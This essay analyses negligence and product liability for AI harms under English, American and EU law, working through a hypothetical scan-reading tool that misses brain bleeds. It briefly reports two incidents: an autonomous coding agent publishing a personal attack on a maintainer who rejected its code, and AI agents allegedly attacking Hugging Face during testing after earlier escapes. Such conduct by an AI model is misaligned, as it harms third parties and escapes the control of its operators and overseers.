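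The Taskforce reaches a similar conclusion for England and Wales. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deploying firm would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" follow *Hughes*. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* infers that developers become more exposed to liability as their systems do more without human input. The Taskforce's Legal Statement defines AI simply as autonomous technology and covers only unintentional harm. It excludes subjects such as intellectual property, data protection and the use of AI by public authorities.

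The Taskforce is less confident about general-purpose models. It thinks their developers are unlikely to owe a duty for uses that were unforeseeable or that others had not tested enough, because such models have so many uses. It compares a developer whose model criminals misuse to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will commit crimes but is not generally liable for them. It would make an exception for a model that was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison because misusing a powerful model could do much more damage than misusing a knife. They also report that the Taskforce thinks courts may find it hard to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable without developing the law further. That view is hard to reconcile with the idea that more autonomy means more liability, and no English court has yet had to decide between them.

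### One failure in the long tail

An invented example helps show how much these writers disagree. A patient has a shunt, a thin tube that drains fluid from the brain. The software mistakes fresh blood next to this model of shunt for part of the device and does not flag the scan. The radiologist also misses the blood, and the patient suffers brain damage. Nobody at the vendor or the hospital had thought of this combination.

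It is one of 200 such oddities, each causing one harmful miss in every 10 million scans. Together they account for the two extra harmful misses a year in the hospital example.

Under *Hughes*, the patient should meet the foreseeability requirement fairly easily, because an untreated bleed is the harm the tool is meant to prevent. She would lose against every defendant if courts instead asked whether anyone foresaw how the injury would come about. An unusual reason for missing a bleed doesn't make the injury a different kind of accident, which answers any argument the defendants might base on *Doughty*.

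Breach is harder to prove, because here too the result depends on how broadly the patient's lawyers describe the risk. At this hospital the shunt problem causes one harmful miss a century, so a precaution aimed only at shunts is worth at most $10,000 a year, and it would be hard to call the hospital careless for not having thought of it. But a human check guards against all 200 oddities, and under the formula its value includes the harm it prevents across all of them. The patient's lawyers should therefore argue that the hospital failed to check, while the hospital's lawyers will want to limit the argument to shunts.

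For a vendor that sells to 100 hospitals of this size, however, the shunt problem causes about one harmful miss a year across all of them, and a fix is worth up to $1 million a year. Testing before sale would probably not have revealed the problem. A trial on 50,000 scans would have a 0.5% chance of including a harmful miss of this type, though about a 63% chance of including at least one of any of the 200 types. So a careful vendor would know that its product had rare failures without knowing what they were. It would have much more trouble defending itself if a second and third hospital had already reported the same problem and it had done nothing.

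Selbst's argument applies to the radiologist only if she had no way to recognise the error. If a competent reader would have seen the blood, this is an ordinary case of careless reading. But if the tool predicts next week's bleeds from scans that look normal to every human expert, she could not have known that the prediction was wrong, however carefully she looked. The patient would then have to show that the hospital was careless in adopting or monitoring the tool, or that the vendor was careless in building it. Those claims don't depend on what the radiologist could see, though the secrecy that worries Selbst makes them harder to prove.

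Herbosch and the Taskforce seem to be right that the ordinary foreseeability test can handle single-purpose tools, and the harder dispute there is about breach. The test is more difficult to apply to general-purpose agents. Yao describes an incident in February 2026 in which a software maintainer turned down code from an autonomous coding agent, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its operator had given it wide freedom to write code and blog, and had not read the post. A court could describe the harm broadly, as an agent with a blog publishing something harmful, which is foreseeable. It could also describe it narrowly, as an agent attacking someone for rejecting its code, which is much less obviously foreseeable. The Taskforce is cautious for this reason, and Herbosch's article covers only systems that perform specific tasks.

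### Proving that carelessness made the difference

The ordinary test of causation is whether the harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's breach. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968), three night watchmen came to an English hospital vomiting, and the doctor on duty sent them home without seeing them. One died of arsenic poisoning. His widow's claim failed because, although the doctor had been careless, proper treatment would have come too late to save her husband.

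This test does not always require anyone to explain the AI system. If the hospital's breach was leaving out the human check, the court needs to know whether a person would have spotted the bleed and whether treatment would then have helped. The check catches three quarters of the extra misses, so without better evidence about her particular scan, a patient can at least argue that it would probably have caught hers.

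The patient would be in a worse position if the only reasonable precaution left out was the second AI system, which catches only a quarter of the errors. Under the Hand formula, a hospital with no other check should buy the system, because it costs $0.1 million and averts $0.5 million of harm. But each patient would probably have suffered the same harm even with it, so all of them could lose their claims, including the one in four whom it would have saved. A firm can therefore leave out a cheap, moderately useful precaution for years and seldom pay damages.

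Lawyers can run the second system on the patient's scan and see whether it flags the bleed, but they can't ask a radiologist to reread it without her suspecting why. The Taskforce also suggests simulations with different inputs or guardrails. If a system's answers vary from one run to the next, the expert can repeat the test. Suppose the vendor's version misses the bleed in 90 runs out of 100, and a version with a safeguard that the vendor carelessly left out misses it in 20. Then the safeguard would have prevented at least 70 of every 90 misses, or 78%, so it more likely than not would have prevented this one. Some American courts already reason this way about toxic substances, and accept that an exposure probably caused an illness if it more than doubled the risk.

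The experiment depends on having the right version of the software and the original inputs. An opaque system does make it harder to prove what a vendor would have built with better training data. The experiment can't easily show this, because that model never existed. Training one for a lawsuit may be very expensive, and the parties would argue about how to do it.

Medical claims raise a further problem, because early treatment often improves a patient's chances without guaranteeing recovery. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's careless diagnosis had reduced a cancer patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords awarded nothing for the lost chance, because the patient would probably not have survived long term even with proper care. Some American states allow compensation for a lost chance in medical cases. A patient whose bleed was already severe when the software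 missed it could win in one of those states and lose in England.

English law sometimes relaxes the but-for test, including where a breach made a *material contribution to damage*. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker became ill from silica dust. His employer was to blame for some of the dust in the air but not for most of it. The worker could not prove that he would have stayed well without the dust his employer was to blame for, but the House of Lords held that he only had to show that it had contributed materially to his illness. The Taskforce added this principle to the final version of its statement. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that it can apply when several parties in breach have each contributed to one injury, though no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Courts already use the principle for industrial disease and clinical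 negligence, and the Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why they could not use it for AI.

The principle might help the patient in the first example. If both the vendor and the radiologist were careless, and the bleed did damage both while her scan sat in the queue and after the radiologist overlooked the blood, she might not have to show which part of the delay made the difference. But the principle helps only when several causes produced the harm together, not when the cause was either a flaw in the software or a fault in the scanner and nobody can tell which.

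There is a more generous exception for some cases of that second type. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to the dust. Scientists could not establish whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the *risk*. The Taskforce mentions *Fairchild* as a possible model where proof of causation is systematically impossible. But courts have not applied it outside personal injury, and a claimant would probably have to show that the evidence could not exist, not just that the vendor had deleted it.

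American rules vary by state. California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Conduct does not normally qualify if the same harm would have happened without it, so most claimants there still have to satisfy something close to the but-for test.

### When the accident itself is evidence

A claimant who can't say what the defendant did wrong can sometimes rely on the accident itself as evidence of negligence. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an upper floor of a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. He didn't know why it fell, but the court reasoned that barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The claimant has to show that accidents of this kind ordinarily result from carelessness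 and that the defendant was responsible for whatever caused this one. The defendant can answer by showing that it took reasonable care. In most American states, a jury may infer negligence but doesn't have to.

The principle fits long-tail failures badly because they happen to careful vendors too, though it seems to suit opaque systems because a claimant can succeed without explaining the failure. For example, if one in ten equally sized vendors is careless, and careless vendors' tools miss five times as many bleeds as careful vendors' tools, the careless vendors account for only 5 in every 14 misses. A miss taken at random therefore probably came from a careful vendor. A single miss would show that the vendor had probably been careless only if carelessness made misses more than nine times as common.

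The inference of negligence should be stronger for failures that a competent vendor would almost never allow, such as software flagging nothing for a night after an update. A cluster of similar misses could also support the inference if careful vendors rarely have such clusters. A single missed bleed of 4 millimetres is very weak evidence by comparison.

Control is the other difficulty, because several companies may have trained, adapted and installed the model. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient in California woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The state's supreme court allowed an inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, so each had to explain their conduct. A patient suing several software companies is in a somewhat similar position. But other courts have applied *Ybarra* sparingly, and a supplier that never dealt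 with the patient has a more remote connection to her than a nurse in the operating theatre.

Yao proposes attaching liability at the point where an agent departed from the task it was given. A log of the user's instructions and the agent's steps can show where that happened, and Yao would make proper logging part of a developer's duty of care. Such logs would settle many disputes about what happened. They would be less useful for a system that reads scans, because its log may contain only an image and the fact that the system did not flag it.

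### The "AI did it" defence and the American principles

California has removed one possible defence by statute. Assembly Bill 316 became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers both the vendor of an AI agent and the firm that deploys it.

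The statute's prohibition is "narrow but targeted", according to the law firm Baker Botts, and leaves most of negligence law as it was. The plaintiff still has to prove a lack of ordinary care. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability and, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, may also argue that somebody else was at fault. In a long-tail case, the defence that the statute bars and the one it allows may differ only in wording. Defendants in California can no longer argue that the agent acted on its own, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would do what it did. Courts will have to stop defendants from presenting the first argument as the second, and the statute doesn't explain how broadly courts should describe the agent's action when they decide whether it was foreseeable.

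The American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatement*, is working on guidance that could help with that. Its project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, aims to set out principles for assigning responsibility for AI harm, based on existing tort law. The institute's council approved the work in October 2024. Participants include judges, professors, lawyers who represent injured people, and lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. In Ballard Spahr's *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026), the project's reporter, Mark Geistfeld of New York University, explains that there are too few AI cases to restate, so the institute is writing principles about what existing law would require once adapted to the technology. Like Herbosch, Geistfeld compares the causation problems with those in medical malpractice, and he also compares them with those in litigation over drugs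 and toxic substances. The project was still in development in May 2026, and its principles will not bind courts even when finished.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over a cyberattack that its AI agents carried out on another company during testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. This is foreseeability in the broad sense of *Hughes*. The state does not need to claim that anyone at OpenAI foresaw which company the agents would attack, or how.

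But the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, not on negligence. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices and nuisance, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation, and the surrender of any resulting profits. It could win by showing that OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures, in which case a judge would not need to decide what a reasonable developer would have foreseen.

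OpenAI's public response may make it harder for the company to argue later that the attack was unforeseeable. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a spokesperson objected to the suit singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it also suggests that the whole industry knew about this kind of failure. OpenAI would then be left to argue mainly about whether its precautions were reasonable. News reports up to late November 2026 mentioned no ruling in the case and no formal answer from OpenAI.

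A suit that Florida filed against OpenAI in June 2026 could address negligence more directly. It concerns harm to ChatGPT users and includes claims for negligence, product liability and unfair trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

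## Product liability for software that is usually right

To win a product liability claim, the patient with the missed bleed would have to show that the software was defective, which is hard when it has read tens of thousands of other scans without harming anyone. American courts recognize three kinds of defect and apply a different test to each. The EU has a single test, which a new Directive extends to software from 9 December 2026.

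### Three kinds of defect in American law

American strict liability developed around mass-produced goods. A Coca-Cola bottle with a hairline crack might explode and injure a customer, who had little hope of finding out what had gone wrong in the factory. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) explains that courts made manufacturers liable for such accidents even if they had taken all reasonable care. Manufacturers were better placed to test their products and could spread the losses through insurance or higher prices. The cracked bottle has a *manufacturing defect*, meaning it departs from its intended design.

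Software that misses a bleed usually has no manufacturing defect, because every hospital runs an identical copy and that copy is exactly what the vendor meant to ship. It would have one if an installation error had corrupted the hospital's copy, or if the vendor had supplied an old version by mistake. A plaintiff could also argue that the vendor intended its software to flag bleeds, so every miss departs from the design. Courts are unlikely to accept this, because it would turn almost any product failure into a manufacturing defect. The plaintiff would have a better argument if the vendor's own specification required the tool to catch 95% of bleeds and the version it shipped caught 85%.

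The vendor's liability for a wrong reading largely depends on what counts as the product. If each reading were a separate product, a wrong one would be like a cracked bottle from a good production line, and the vendor would be strictly liable for it. If the product is the model, the wrong reading results from a design the vendor chose.

A product made exactly as planned can still be defective. It has a *design defect* if the plan itself was unreasonably dangerous. The defect is a *failure to warn* if the manufacturer should have told users about a risk that wasn't obvious but didn't. Sharkey notes that most courts now judge both by reasonableness, so a plaintiff who alleges either has to prove something close to negligence.

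A failure-to-warn claim suits errors of a known type. If the vendor knows that its tool tends to miss older blood and thin bleeds along the falx, it should tell radiologists, and a line in the manual that the software "may miss some bleeds" might not be enough. The patient would still have to persuade the court that the radiologist would have read a better warning and looked longer. For the hypothetical failure on scans showing a particular shunt, the vendor had nothing specific to warn about when it sold the tool. But the duty to warn can arise after a sale, once the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk. Sharkey concludes that AI developers cannot test a model before release, document the tests and then ignore what happens when people use it.

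### Two tests for a bad design

Most claims about rare errors will therefore concern design. Under the *risk-utility test*, a jury weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement* on product liability also requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, one that would have reduced the risk while keeping what was useful about the product. Sharkey calls this version especially demanding and says that few courts have adopted it in full, although most use some form of risk-utility test. California's rule favors plaintiffs more, because once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This could matter a great deal when only the vendor understands the software.

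For almost any missed bleed, an expert could probably find or train a model that would have caught it. That isn't enough under the *Restatement* if the other model would have introduced equal or greater dangers elsewhere. Suppose the vendor with 100 hospital customers retrains its model to fix the shunt problem, which causes about one harmful miss a year across all of them. Retraining can change how the model reads every other kind of scan. If the new version causes one new harmful miss a year on those scans, the total number of harmful misses stays about the same, though different patients are hurt.

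The patient would do better to propose a change that guards against many unusual scans at once. The software could, for example, set aside the 1% of scans that look least like its training data for a second person to read. The 100 hospitals together read 10 million scans a year, so this would cost $0.8 million a year at the earlier example's $8 per human check. The software causes 200 extra harmful misses a year across those hospitals, at $1 million each, so preventing one a year would cover the cost. The vendor's best reply, that the software can't identify which scans it is likely to get wrong, is weak here because even a randomly chosen 1% would contain about two of the 200 misses.

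A competitor's product can also serve as the alternative. Someone whose hospital used one of the weaker tools in the Stockholm study could point to the best one, which was already on sale and caught far more of the same bleeds. The weaker tool's vendor might reply that the best one raises more false alarms or needs equipment the hospital doesn't have.

The *consumer-expectations test* asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The test comes from the 1965 *Restatement*. The 1998 version largely confined it to manufacturing defects, though some states still use it for design. Few patients know how many bleeds scan-reading software should catch. Radiologists do, but they know that every such tool misses some. California lets juries use the test only where everyday experience tells people how safe a product should be, so a court there would probably apply the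 risk-utility test to the missed bleed.

When juries use the consumer expectations test, a rare error could lead to either result. People who think computers don't make mistakes would consider a product defective after any error, while people who have read many notices that AI can make mistakes may expect very little. A vendor could then lower the legal standard for its own product by advertising that it is unreliable. The risk-utility test has the advantage of depending much less on expectations.

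### What an average error rate leaves out

The Geneva software missed a bleed in about one scan in forty, but most scans contain no bleed. It missed roughly one bleed in six, and most of the cases in which the only bleed was a chronic subdural haematoma. A vendor would naturally quote the first figure, but the last is the relevant one for a patient with a chronic subdural haematoma.

A jury considering a design defect looks at the feature that caused the injury. A car that protects its passengers unusually well in most crashes can still have a defective fuel tank. Scan-reading software with an excellent overall record could likewise be defective in how it handles older blood, if the vendor could have improved that without making the rest of the tool worse. Even a high error rate, though, doesn't prove a defect if nobody could have built anything better.

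The harder case is a tool that makes patients safer overall but harms some who would otherwise have been fine. Suppose a tool used alongside radiologists prevents three harmful misses a year at each hospital and causes two, perhaps because radiologists relax when it flags nothing. Under the risk-utility test, the three prevented misses count in the tool's favour. The two patients it harms will lose unless they can describe a design that would have kept most of the benefit and avoided some of the harm, even if they show that they would have been better off without the tool.

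### Is software a product?

None of these tests applies unless the software is a product, and American courts have disagreed about that for decades. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because they are technical tools, and suggested in passing that software might resemble the charts. But in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that an algorithm for estimating the risk of releasing a defendant before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it provided information and guidance.

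Social media cases have produced a similar split. In 2023, a California state judge rejected product liability claims against several platforms but let negligence claims go ahead. A month later, a federal judge in the same state considered whether each of the platforms' features resembled a tangible product, and allowed some of the claims.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida applied this reasoning to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to characters on the company's app, took his own life. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The ruling decided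 only that the claims could proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court considered the case.

Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid the question of whether software is a product by suing for negligence. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in negligence to a young woman for harm caused by the design of their platforms, without having to decide whether an app is a product. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI includes a product liability claim, so it may force a court to decide whether ChatGPT is one.

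The distinction in *Garcia* between design and content is easy to apply to a missing age check but hard to apply to a wrong answer. If a chatbot tells a user with a brain bleed to take aspirin and go to bed, the error is in the content, but it also results from how the vendor built the model. A flag from scan-reading software is also information, though much closer to an aeronautical chart than to a book. Sharkey would stop asking whether a thing is tangible or looks like a service. Strict liability arose because new technologies exposed many people to serious danger, and Sharkey would treat AI as a product for the same reason.

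### Who is liable under the new EU Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles for member states that software is a product. Its recitals say this includes AI systems, even if customers reach them through the cloud. But information is still not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken that view in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of a few minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. Chatbot vendors will presumably cite that case when someone is harmed by following a bad answer. The claimant can reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer, and the Directive doesn't resolve who is right.

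The vendor is liable as the manufacturer, and so is a company that sells someone else's system under its own name. If a defective component, such as a general-purpose model inside a diagnostic tool, caused the problem, the patient can also sue the component's maker. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a vendor builds such software into a commercial product, the vendor is liable for the software's defects instead of the volunteers who wrote it.

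A hospital that only uses the tool is not liable under the Directive, though the patient can still sue it under national law. The hospital becomes a manufacturer if it develops a tool for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a tool outside the vendor's control and then puts it into service. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in product safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A hospital that retrains scan-reading software on its own patients' scans could meet that definition without realising it.

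The patient can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for resulting losses such as lost income. She can also claim for damage to property, unless it is used exclusively for professional purposes, and for the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. She cannot claim for pure economic loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will therefore be liable without fault for injuries but not for money the agent loses.

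Member states can no longer cap what a manufacturer owes. The 1985 Directive let them cap liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least 70 million ECU (the euro's predecessor). Ending that option could matter for software, because one bad update may injure people in hundreds of hospitals.

### When software that is usually right is defective

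Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large may expect, not what this patient hoped for. They must take account of several factors that matter to AI, including the product's ability to keep learning after sale and whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example of such a product, and a tool that looks for bleeds is quite similar. This last factor helps the patient, but it is only one of several, and a court could still decide that nobody is entitled to expect a detector that never misses.

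The vendor would probably rely on its instructions, which may say that a radiologist must read every scan. The court would consider them along with other factors, but under the recitals a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that could go wrong. The American consumer-expectations test might be more lenient toward a vendor with an ordinary disclaimer. The recitals also state that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. On its own, that statement would cover nearly every long-tail failure. But recitals can't override the articles, and Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove a defect.

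An English case under the 1985 rules applied strict liability to a defect that the supplier could not have detected. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some bags of blood carried the virus, but the public did not, and nobody could then test individual bags for it. The High Court held that the infected bags were defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood.

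A vendor would answer that an infected bag differs from the other bags, whereas every copy of its software is the same. The missed bleed would then resemble a side effect of a drug, which may be acceptable if the drug does enough good. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), a later English case about metal hip implants, the court took that more flexible approach and held that it could weigh a product's benefits. But identical copies also make it easier for later claimants to rely on an earlier victory, because the recitals allow a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Every installation of the same software version would seem to qualify.

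### Updates and undiscoverable defects

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Under the new Directive, they can't use this defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within their control. A vendor that can still send updates has control, so if a March update makes a product sold in January unsafe, the vendor can't avoid liability by showing that the January version was safe. The Directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but it makes the vendor liable if the lack of one leaves the product unsafe. The vendor isn't liable if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it.

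The most important defence for rare failures is the *development risk* defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that, while the product was under its control, the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew.

In the shunt case, the defence depends on how a court describes the defect, as foreseeability does in negligence. If the court says the software confuses fresh blood with one model of shunt, the vendor can argue that nobody had enough scans to discover this. But engineers have known for years that such software can fail on unusual scans without flagging them. *A v National Blood Authority* supports this broader description, because the court refused the defence once the general risk was known, even though nobody could tell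 which bags were infected. The defence also weakens over time, since a vendor that can still update the software would find it very hard to claim that the defect was undiscoverable once another hospital had reported the shunt problem.

Member states may exclude or limit this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, Hungary will limit it for medicines, and Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. A patient could therefore win a case in Finland that they would lose in Germany over the same error.

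### Help with proof

The claimant still bears the burden of proof, but the Directive helps her considerably. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The vendor may have to compile new documents and explain them clearly. It cannot refuse on the grounds of trade secrets, though the court can restrict who sees them. In the missed-bleed case, this could give the patient the test results that the Stockholm vendors preferred to keep anonymous.

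A court must then presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the vendor fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules that were meant to prevent this kind of harm, which can include a failure to keep required logs;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. As with *res ipsa loquitur*, a night in which the software flagged nothing would fit this better than a single missed bleed. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

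AI vendors are likely to dispute Article 10(4) most. It applies when, even after disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the link is *likely* for the court to presume it. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works, or even why it is hard to explain. The vendor can try to rebut this presumption, like all the others.

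These rules help with facts the patient can't see, such as how the model behaves on older blood, but they don't settle how many missed bleeds the public has to accept. The patient and the vendor could agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether the tool was defective, and no presumption can resolve that. Claimants will probably do best when they can compare the tool with something definite, such as a safety standard, the vendor's specification or a better competing product.

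Under Article 13, the vendor stays fully liable even if a third party contributed to the harm. If the software was defective and the radiologist also read the scan carelessly, the patient can still recover full compensation from the vendor. Her compensation may be reduced only if she, or someone she is responsible for, was at fault.

### Late member states

The Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which would have left products released that day under neither the old law nor the new one. The EU corrected it in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new, so a big enough update could bring an old tool under the new rules.

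Member states must pass their own laws by 9 December, but only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, according to Reed Smith. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps without publishing one, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's Bundestag scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the law passed that week. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) told German readers to expect the new rules for apps and AI from 9 December. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), so it will almost certainly miss the deadline.

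Claimants suffer when their country is late in putting a Directive into national law, because they generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and claimants may be able to claim damages from the state, but an Austrian patient would rather have a claim against the vendor.

Reed Smith also found that Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive, since states generally can't be more or less strict than it is. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that within the United Kingdom, Northern Ireland must implement the Directive, while England and Wales still use the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Scan-reading software could therefore count as a product in Belfast but not in London.

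### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault, including claims against firms that deploy AI. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The national laws of the 27 member states therefore still govern claims against a careless hospital and claims for losses that the new product liability rules leave out.

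On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring such rules back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the act to cover testing and development too, and compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI safety, is already a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has said much the same. The dispute doesn't strictly follow party lines. A researcher interviewed by Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* lists Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law.

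The phone charger is a poor example for van Sparrentak's case, because manufacturers are already strictly liable for exploding chargers and will soon be liable for defective AI on the same terms. A better example is harm caused during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The new Directive compensates only natural persons, and Hugging Face is a company. The Directive also applies only to products that someone has put on the market or into service, which may not include a model under test.

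Kokalari's answer also has a gap, because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't compensate victims. The Act would help victims indirectly, since breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that a product is defective. But the EU has delayed a core part of the Act, and until it takes effect, claimants will have fewer rules to rely on for the systems that part covers.

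### American bills

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deploying firm could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. A patient would still have to prove more than that the system's reading was wrong. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless passed first. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties have since pushed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI.

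The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. It has no legal force unless a state enacts it. The bill would treat advanced general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Developers, distributors and deploying firms whose conduct helped cause the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover full damages from any one of them. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted unexpectedly. It would also have to keep test results and logs for at least six years or risk having a court hold their absence against it.

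The bill wouldn't help the patient with the missed bleed, because it excludes models built and used for a single well-defined task. If the hospital had used a general-purpose model to read her scan, harmful outputs would count as "the product of the model", whether or not anyone foresaw them. The bill leaves defectiveness to the state's existing tests and adds factors such as whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. The more natural reading is therefore that an unforeseen error can lead to liability but isn't automatically a defect, though a plaintiff might argue that the quoted phrase makes each wrong answer a defective product, like the cracked bottle.

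### Strict liability or contract

Somebody has to bear the cost of errors that remain after everyone has been careful. The main argument for strict liability is that the vendor can spread that cost across its customers, while the patient would bear it alone. The vendor also sees errors from every hospital and can look for improvements that a court would never think to require. Under negligence, a vendor that has taken reasonable care has little reason to look further. Sharkey adds that the threat of lawsuits makes companies gather information about risks that regulators can later use to write better rules.

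The best objection to strict liability for vendors is that a vendor may have to pay for the harm its product causes without earning much from the harm it prevents. Suppose a tool prevents three harmful misses a year at each hospital and causes two, each miss does $1 million of harm, and the tool saves no labour. Patients are $1 million a year better off with it. But a hospital that bears only 40% of the harm from its own misses will pay at most $1.2 million a year for the tool. The vendor would owe $2 million for the two misses, so it won't sell. The problem would disappear if the hospital bore the full cost of its own misses, because it would then pay up to $3 million. So strict liability for vendors works badly if the law lets too many human errors go uncompensated. Requiring proof of a defect reduces the problem, since the vendor then won't owe damages for every miss.

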